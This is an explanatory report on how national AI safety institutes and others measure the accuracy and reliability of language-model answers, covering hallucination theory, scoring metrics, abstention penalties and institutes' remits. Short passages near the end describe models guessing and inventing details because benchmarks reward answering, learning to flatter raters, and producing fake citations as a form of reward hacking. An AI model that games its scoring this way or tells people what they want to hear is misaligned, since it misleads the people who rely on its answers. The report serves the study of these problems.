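# How national AI safety institutes test the accuracy and reliability of AI-generated content

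## What accuracy and reliability mean for AI-generated text

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and develop methods for testing them. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of what they test is the answers, summaries and reports written by large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text. This text is often right and sometimes wrong, but its tone is equally confident either way, so the wording gives readers little help in judging its accuracy. Measuring how often it is wrong requires some agreement on what counts as wrong, and the usual terms (accuracy, grounding, completeness and reliability) are easy to confuse.

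CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. Its name recently changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's October 2026 article *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The article also noted an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

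### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a number. The model starts from the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this draw sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

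Suppose a shop's website has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of headphones, and the correct answer is 14 days. The model gives the token "14" a probability of 70%, "21" a probability of 20% and "30" a probability of 10%. At temperature 1, 30% of customers get a wrong deadline. At 0.5 the share of wrong answers falls to about 9%, and at 2 it rises to about 48%. Near zero, the chatbot writes "14" almost every time, which helps only because the most likely token is correct. If "21" were the most likely token, a temperature near zero would give nearly every customer the same wrong deadline.

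A language model can give a false statement a high probability because pretraining, the first stage of its training, teaches it to match the distribution of a very large body of text, and a false sentence can fit that distribution as well as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalized this as a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They considered a yes/no test of whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid when the model's probability for it exceeds a certain threshold. They showed that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in the test, minus two corrections. Those corrections are small when false candidates far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

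A model can learn to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any given person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all its training text was true. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

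The theorem does not make falsehood inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and later training can teach a model to hold back answers. But it does indicate where to expect errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies which found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. One shop's refund rules are very rare in that text. A chatbot with no access to them can still give a refund deadline, which will be one typical of shops.

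### Accuracy, completeness and grounding

Researchers call AI output a hallucination when it is false or made up but reads as fact. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the user supplied. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) puts both under one heading in its voluntary guidance for companies, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), but recommends a different measurement for each.

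Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims within an answer, that are correct. Completeness is the share of the required information that the answer contains. An answer is grounded if the document the system received supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true.

To measure any of these on a long answer, a tester first splits the answer into separate claims. In IMDA's example, a reply about wireless headphones contains five claims: the customer can get a refund, she must return the headphones within 14 days, she pays the return shipping, the refund is for the full price, and it arrives within five to seven business days. Suppose all five match the shop's current rules, but the return period was 21 days until last week and nobody has updated the policy page the chatbot uses.

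| The chatbot's reply | Accuracy | Completeness | Grounding in the old page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the headphones within 14 days for a full refund. | 3 of 3 claims | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Return the headphones within 21 days for a full refund. You pay the shipping, and the money arrives in five to seven business days. | 4 of 5 claims | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| You can return the headphones for a full refund. They also work with a cable. | 3 of 3 claims | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

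The reply with the 21-day deadline has a perfect grounding score, but a customer who relies on it and comes in on day 18 is refused a refund. Comparing the reply with the page can't catch this error, because the error is in the page. IMDA therefore tells companies to keep both the chatbot's documents and the testers' reference answers current. The same problem can arise under the international definition of accuracy in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from two international standards bodies. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true", so a shop that accepts its old page as true will measure its chatbot as accurate.

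Completeness and accuracy trade off against each other. The shortest reply contains no errors but omits the shipping cost. IMDA suggests that a question-answering system may reasonably prioritize correctness, since users can ask again, but a customer who doesn't know about the shipping charge has no reason to ask about it. The counts also treat every claim alike, although a wrong deadline harms the customer far more than a wrong estimate of when the money arrives. IMDA's formula for completeness divides the number of accurate claims in the answer by the number of claims in the expected answer, so a tester has to exclude extra claims, such as the remark about the cable, or the score will be too high.

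The cable remark is true but does not appear on the policy page, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the rule used. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date, a name or a number is false. The rules agree on a plain correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail added that the reference does not mention, such as the cable remark.

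This matters because testers often want to measure correctness but apply the faithfulness rule without noticing. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for correctness and compared those labels with automated ones. Many of the automated methods erred mostly in one direction. For most combinations of grading model and answering model, the automated labels were closer to the human ones when the instructions spelled out factual correctness than when they asked for support in the reference. The human labelling also relied on the reference, since the annotators consulted other sources only when the reference did not settle a claim. With the shop's old page as the reference, this procedure would fail the true 14-day reply and pass the false 21-day one.

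### Reliability

All three measures describe a single answer. A shop deciding whether to leave the chatbot running for a year also needs to know its reliability, which ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions. To apply this definition to the chatbot, someone has to specify what is required (the right deadline every time, or 95 times in 100), for how long, and for which customers and questions. An accuracy score without these details gives little information about reliability. The definition also covers the case of the old policy page, where the chatbot answered correctly until last week and now fails, although nobody changed anything in it.

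*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* is a chapter of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that NIST released in January 2023 and is now revising. The chapter lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, transparency and fairness, and treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for the others. Under the ISO definition it adopts, a system is valid when objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A high score on a general-knowledge exam, for example, does not show that a chatbot can handle refunds.

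Random sampling is one reason a system can be accurate on average and still unreliable. A customer can ask a shop's chatbot the same question twice and read "14 days" the first time and "21 days" the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, explains why an average score hides this inconsistency. Two chatbots could each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If one gets the same 30 questions wrong every time, the shop can find those questions and send them to a member of staff. If the other has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the shop has no fixed list of bad questions to find, and the probability that the chatbot answers a given question correctly five times in a row is only about 17%.

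Testers use "consistency" to mean stability across repeated runs. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. For the chatbot, that means performing just as well when customers misspell "refund", ask whether they can "still send these back", or mix two questions in one message. NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody planned for, where it asks that a system limit the harm it does as well as keep working.

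### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. IMDA compares its three parts to a school exam. The dataset is the question paper, usually with an answer key. The metric is the marking scheme, the quantity used to report the result. The evaluator is whoever or whatever does the marking. For the refund chatbot, the dataset might be 50 customer questions with correct answers from the shop's staff. The metric might be the percentage of correct replies, and the evaluator might be a short program that checks whether each reply matches the key.

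Each part can distort the result on its own. If the answer key dates from before the rule change, correct replies lose marks. If the program requires an exact match, it rejects "two weeks" where the key has "14 days", which a person would accept, as would most LLM judges (language models that grade the output of other systems). The metric can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 20, while a second model gets the same 80 right but guesses at the other 20 and gets five right. The second model scores 85 to the first model's 80, despite making 15 false statements.

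### The model, the application and the origin of the text

The shop bought access to a language model and built an application around it. IMDA lists the usual parts of such an application: a system prompt with standing instructions ("answer only questions about this shop"), a store of documents, a retrieval step that picks out the relevant ones, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the technical term for the combination of document store, retrieval and text generation.

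Testing a model alone does not show how accurate an application built on it will be. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, measures what a model can answer from its training, so the result does not depend on which shop later uses the model. Two shops can use the same model and get chatbots of very different accuracy because only one keeps its policy page up to date. An application may also be expected to decline questions that a general assistant could reasonably discuss. For example, IMDA expects a shop's chatbot to decline to discuss whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes.

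IMDA recommends testing an application first as a whole, by its output, and then part by part. Testing the parts is useful even when the output looks good, because a chatbot can retrieve an irrelevant document and still write the correct answer, and a test of the output alone would miss that fault.

If the shop lets its software issue the refund as well as explain it, the final text is an even smaller part of the evidence, because the software could tell the customer the right deadline and then refund the wrong card. Such a system is an agent, meaning that it uses tools and changes things outside the conversation. IMDA launched a separate kit for testing agents on 14 October 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, the kit calls for examining the whole course of an agent's work, including which tools it used, what information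 it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

Accuracy is also separate from origin. Some developers build a watermark into their models' output, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect later. Other firms sell detectors that estimate from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. A watermark on the chatbot's reply could show that a particular model wrote "21 days", but the customer would still have to ask the shop whether that was the deadline. IMDA's wider framework for generative AI lists "content provenance" and "testing and assurance" as separate dimensions.

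## What the national institutes have set out to study

Governments set up most of these institutes to study severe risks from the most advanced AI models, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, rather than everyday errors such as a wrong refund deadline. Singapore and Japan, however, test accuracy in its own right. Elsewhere, institutes mostly check accuracy as part of testing what a model can do, since they have to decide which answers are correct. In other cases, another government body that works alongside the institute handles it.

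### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK opened the first institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said its mission was to minimize surprise from rapid advances in AI and named four subjects for testing: abilities that would help malicious actors, harms to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control over them. Harms to society included biased output, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. Factual accuracy was not on the list, though the paper's introduction warned that realistic but false AI content could reduce public trust in information.

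In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry. A government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been among the institute's priorities in 2023, so the change narrowed its remit, which had never included accuracy.

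*Our Research Agenda*, published by UK AISI in May 2025, is the fullest public account of the programme. UK AISI chooses subjects by weighing three things: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on solutions. Most of the subjects are forms of misuse or loss of control. Unreliable output appears once, as one of six large-scale risks that researchers plan to model under a societal resilience programme that was new in 2025. They are interested in it as a danger to health or security, and intend to study it through interviews, case studies, field observation and data on how people use AI. These methods could show how errors affect people but would not measure how often errors occur.

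A separate team works on the science of evaluations, and its stated goal is measurement that is "accurate, robust, and useful in decision making". Here "accurate" describes the test, not the model's text, but the work also helps anyone counting wrong answers, because a faulty grader makes scores unreliable on any subject. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of publications, shows the same balance, with studies of cyberattacks, biology and safeguards making up most of it up to October 2026. The few items close to accuracy include a 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, a 2025 statistical framework for checking LLM judges, and an April 2026 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

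Capability testing also differs from accuracy testing because UK AISI wants to know the most a model can do. Its staff therefore improve the prompts, give the model tools and sometimes train it further, a process testers call elicitation. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A security institute has good reason to report the higher figure, because an attacker who can recognize a correct solution needs only one. But a customer who asks a shop's chatbot a question once, with the same 30% chance of a correct reply, has a 70% chance of being misinformed.

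### The US institute and the rest of NIST

In the United States, two parts of NIST share the work. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) assigned CAISI to evaluate leading American and foreign models. The task of the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, when accuracy was already a familiar part of the job, NIST wrote that the testing of AI models "needs to go beyond performance and accuracy" to reflect risks to people and society. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a list of tasks. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to compare American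 systems with those of adversaries, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign ones. The list does not mention the accuracy of what models write. The center was renamed again following an executive order of 29 September 2026, but its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has essentially the same list with "SI" in place of "AI".

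CAISI nevertheless grades many answers. Its automated tests cover software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, and each score is the share of tasks done correctly. It has also written guidance that applies well beyond security. This consists of reports on statistical models and on monitoring AI systems after release, and a draft on benchmarks, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened for comment until March 2026.

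Most of the gaps CAISI's staff see in the field are in measuring accuracy and reliability. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask whether a test that counts correct answers to mathematics problems measures mathematical reasoning, as people usually claim. They ask which kinds of test can separate a system's best or worst performance from its average reliability, when testers can trust an LLM judge, and how well pre-release results predict behaviour after release. They also note that many evaluations have no human baseline, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether a diagnostic tool scores better or worse than a doctor. These are open questions, and they do not promise a programme to answer each of them.

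America's AI Action Plan, released by the White House in July 2025, recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, but also recommends testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI has published a finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance such narratives. These tests examine whether a model's statements can be trusted, but only for one political source of distortion.

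Accuracy comes closest to being an aim at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). NIST describes the laboratory's mission as strengthening trust in the technology through measurement, guidance on testing, and standards. The laboratory's GenAI programme evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) includes studies with participants. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, lets developers submit models for testing on data that NIST does not release, which reduces the risk that the models were trained on the questions. Its first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it adds little yet to the testing of written answers. In August NIST asked for comments on a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which covers testing,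 evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and is meant for many different applications.

The future of the security side is less clear. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a center with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress had asked why. Two former officials told the AP that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Guidance on methods is still being published, however. About two weeks after that article, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a CAISSI draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much access to AI adds to what people can do without it. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February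 2027.

### The Network

The institutes began to coordinate formally in November 2024, when Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its founding document was a statement agreed in Seoul that May. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were possible members, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. India is not a member. Not every member has an institute, and the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) refers to both institutes and "government mandated offices".

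The first meeting covered the testing of general-purpose models, risk assessment and synthetic content (material generated by AI). NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content. That total fits the individual pledges if only one year of South Korea's four-year commitment is counted. The research was to cover techniques that reveal where content came from and safeguards against sexual abuse imagery, impersonation and fraud, neither of which tests whether a text is true.

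The institutes came to study accuracy through testing models. The Network's first joint exercise, a pilot by the US, UK and Singapore institutes, covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and hallucination when a model is supposed to answer from a given document.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, grouped it with the British and American name changes. The effect on accuracy was different, however, because the two national institutes had narrowed their subjects to security,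 while the Network moved towards questions of method that apply to any subject.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out points on which members reported agreement in February 2026. It says that evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for, and whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They should also report uncertainty, take different languages and cultures into account, and check for faults in the test by reading transcripts (the full records of what a model was shown, wrote and did). Members had not settled how to test a whole application as opposed to a model, which a company with a customer chatbot needs to know. They also disagreed over whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how harm could come about. Some evaluators start that way, but a score on a public benchmark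 often measures no particular risk.

By July 2026, when members met in Seoul, the Network had finished its first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, eliciting performance and finding bugs. Work on agents comes next. Members have different aims for this cooperation. UK AISI stresses that people will trust and adopt AI only if they understand why it behaves as it does. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's stated purposes.

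### Singapore, Japan and the other institutes

Singapore has gone furthest in studying accuracy as a subject of its own, and much of the work comes from IMDA, the government body that wrote the Starter Kit for companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute works on the question the Network left open. Its 2026 post on testing AI systems covers how to build realistic test environments and representative sets of questions, how to choose metrics for both answers and the steps that lead to them, and how to combine fixed rules, LLM judges and people in the grading. A company could use these methods to measure how often its chatbot is wrong.

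Japan's institute has a guide to what evaluators should look at, which includes hallucination and misinformation among several concerns. Japan also led the Network's second joint exercise with Singapore and the UK. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), that exercise examined whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. This is a test of robustness more than of factual accuracy.

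For the remaining bodies, accuracy is at most a by-product.

| Body | Published work nearest to accuracy | Place of accuracy in that work |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research programme with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, including work on synthetic content in courts; post on what evaluators should disclose | By-product of work on test methods |
| INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security | Post on what evaluators should put first when time, access and expertise are short | By-product of work on test methods |
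| EU AI Office | Joint exercises; the Network's discussions of synthetic content | By-product of joint testing |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Joint exercises; agreement of May 2026 with UK AISI on good practice in evaluation | By-product of joint testing |
| Kenya's government office | Joint exercises | By-product of joint testing |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | $1.8 million a year for four years, for detecting synthetic content and reducing its risks | Absent from this funding |
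| India's AI Safety Institute | Calls for projects on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias | Absent from these subjects |

The Canadian and French posts give advice that also applies to testing accuracy. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding material that could help attackers or leak into a model's training data. Tests of everyday accuracy carry little risk of helping attackers, but their questions could still leak. INESIA, the French institute, recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something.

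### Whether accuracy is an institute's business

Those who want the institutes to concentrate on severe risks argue, in part, that only a state can run some of the tests. The UK government made this case when it founded its institute, saying that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which private evaluators lack. A shop can check its own refund chatbot because its staff know the rules, but it cannot find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. The institutes have small teams, and the American one also has a small budget, so time spent on chatbots leaves less time for work that nobody else can do.

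Another argument is that a public body that marks answers about elections or recent history must decide which answers are correct, and its critics will accuse it of policing opinion. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the guise of national security, and the British statement that set aside freedom of speech as a topic suggests a similar worry. This is a reason to choose the questions carefully, but it applies much less to refund periods, drug doses or the contents of a supplied document, where people of any party can check the answer.

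Princeton University researchers who commented on CAISI's benchmark draft noted that it concentrated on capability and asked CAISI to make reliability a separate objective. They cited evidence from 14 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of the models' consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly. The researchers called the findings preliminary and based on few benchmarks. If the pattern holds, an institute that tracks only capability will miss reliability problems that persist as models become more capable.

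Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy organization, quoted by the Associated Press, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of the Princeton study, also quoted by the Associated Press, pointed out that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even when booking a flight, and that an agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way.

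The two sides differ most over whether a public body needs to test accuracy at all. According to the UK institute's founding paper, developers' own safety tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify the results. The same problems apply to companies' accuracy figures. A shop owner may be able to check a chatbot's answers about refunds, but a patient cannot check a medical chatbot, and its seller has an interest in choosing a flattering test. In Singapore, a public body writes the method and companies run the tests. This costs little and leaves scarce specialists free to study the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but the guidance is voluntary, so patients still depend on the seller to test properly and publish bad results.

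## Tests that compare an answer with a known one

The cheapest way to start testing a medical chatbot is with a set of questions with known answers, whether the seller or a public institute runs the test. The tester writes a correct answer to each question, called the reference, and compares the system's output with it. A few lines of code can make this comparison when the expected answer is a single letter. Longer answers need more elaborate methods, which introduce errors of their own.

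### Matching words

The strictest method is exact match, which gives an answer one point if it matches the reference character for character and zero otherwise. Programs usually ignore capitalization and punctuation, and testers can list several accepted forms of an answer, such as "14 days", "fourteen days" and "two weeks". A correct answer in a form not on the list still scores zero, so a failed match does not prove that the answer is a hallucination, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of short factual answers.

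The program also has to find the answer within the output, and it can make serious errors in doing so. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers asked models to put "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but their scoring program ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong was therefore scored on one of the options it had rejected. Models that answered briefly were not affected. On one test, the fault gave the researchers' own retrained model a false lead of 29.8 percentage points. That was 18 times the expected random error, so a statistical significance test would not have caught it. The researchers now advise scoring the requested line first and reporting how often it is missing.

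Scoring by word overlap gives an answer partial credit for matching some of the reference's words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
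| 14 days | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| You can return them within 14 days | Yes | 0 | 0.44 |
| Two weeks | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| 21 days | No | 0 | 0.50 |

The full sentence has perfect recall, but only two of its seven words are in the reference. The false reply outscores two correct replies because it contains "days", one of the reference's two words.

ROUGE is a family of overlap scores designed for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "You can return the headphones within 14 days", the reply "You cannot return the headphones within 14 days" contains seven of its eight words and five of its seven pairs. The reply therefore has a recall of 88% on ROUGE-1 and 71% on ROUGE-2, although it means the opposite. The paraphrase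 "Send them back inside two weeks" scores zero on both. These scores are still useful for comparing versions of one system, because they take very little computation and give the same result every time.

Comparing texts by meaning lets "two weeks" score well against "14 days". A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. BERTScore, a well-known variant, compares embeddings of individual words, matching each word with the closest one in the other text. But "21 days" also scores well against "14 days", because sentences about return periods use both in the same way. The method measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so a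 wrong number or a "not" barely changes the score.

### Checking one claim at a time

For long answers, testers split the text into claims and check each one. For example, a patient might ask a medical chatbot how to take an antibiotic. The pharmacist's reference contains eight claims: the dose, how often to take it, for how many days, that it should be taken with food, that the patient should finish the course, that she should avoid alcohol, the most common side effect, and when to call a doctor. The chatbot's reply makes five claims: that she should take one tablet, three times a day, for five days, with food, and finish the course. All match the reference except the number of days, which should be seven.

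Four of the five claims are correct, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. The reply covers four of the eight claims in the reference, so completeness is 4/8, or 50%. F1, which combines the two scores, is 0.62, but the separate scores are more useful here because they reflect different problems. The chatbot needs to correct the duration and mention alcohol.

Both figures depend on how the tester splits the text. If "one tablet" and "three times a day" count as a single claim, precision for the same reply drops to 3/4, or 75%, and completeness to 3/7, or 43%. Testers can compare two systems only if they split both systems' replies in the same way. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so the tester replaces "it" in "take it with food" with the name of the drug. Separating the claims can lose meaning. "Finish the course" counts as correct, but a patient who follows it with the wrong duration would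 stop two days early.

Splitting answers into claims and checking them by hand is slow, so developers now usually give the work to an LLM, which can also make errors. Aigazine reported such results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. A system card is a developer's report of its own tests of a new model. An AI grader with web access found errors in about 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 and 1.5% for GPT-5.1, the version in between. But 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contained at least one major error. Readers usually care about the share of responses with an error, which grows with the length of the response. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 30 claims has about a 21% chance of containing an error.

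### Questions a system should decline

Some questions have no answer in the text the system receives. If the shop's returns page doesn't mention gifts without a receipt, a chatbot asked about them should tell the customer that. Testers include such questions because they otherwise couldn't detect a system that gives an answer even when the text has none. SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test that institutes used in their first joint exercise, has both answerable and unanswerable questions.

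A single score can mislead when a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. If half the questions have no answer, a system that declines every question scores 50%, and so does a system that answers every question and gets all the answerable ones right. The tester has to report both the share of answerable questions the system answered correctly and the share of unanswerable ones it declined.

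The same problem arises when a question does have an answer but the model doesn't know it. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 30. A leads 60 to 55 on accuracy, but B leads 40 to 20 if each wrong answer loses a point. Someone who relied on B would have read 15 false answers instead of 40.

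A tester can set the penalty for wrong answers so that answering is worthwhile only above a given level of confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses p points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)p, which is positive when c/(1 − c) is greater than p. To make answering worthwhile only when c is above a threshold t, the tester sets p = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9 points.

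| Points lost per error | Answering pays above | Model A | Model B | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −80 | 0 |

B scores higher than A when the penalty for an error is more than a fifth of a point. If the two are the same model except that A always guesses, then A got 5 right and 25 wrong on the questions that B declined. Its guesses were right one time in six, and the formula gives a penalty of exactly a fifth of a point for a threshold of one in six. At a penalty of 9 points per error, the model that never answers scores higher than both. That ranking is reasonable for a system that gives drug doses but absurd for one that suggests titles for a poem, so the tester has to choose a penalty that suits the system's use.

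### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking is a main reason why models keep making things up through the later training that turns them into useful assistants. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

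They argue that new hallucination tests would not solve this, because the many existing tests would still reward guessing, and they propose changing the existing tests instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t, and would state that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) Older versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, as have Indian entrance exams such as the JEE. The threshold needs to be stated because developers could otherwise dispute whether a cautious or a bold model deserves the higher score. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

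The mathematics is sound, but it describes the best strategy for someone taking a test, so it explains how models behave only if developers train or select them to do well on such tests. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how many false statements come from it. Kalai and colleagues named both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but did not separate them by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to find the fact is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest response differs. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, and describe their work as a complement to the 2025 argument rather than a correction of it.

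Others accept the argument and add causes. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training that rewards long and confident answers also pushes models to invent details, and using an LLM as the grader makes this worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the scoring account alongside two others, one of which concerns human feedback. People who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter, and new marking rules for benchmarks would not change that.

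The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reject this because a system could decline every question it cannot look up or calculate. The two groups disagree partly because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, including declining a question that has an answer.

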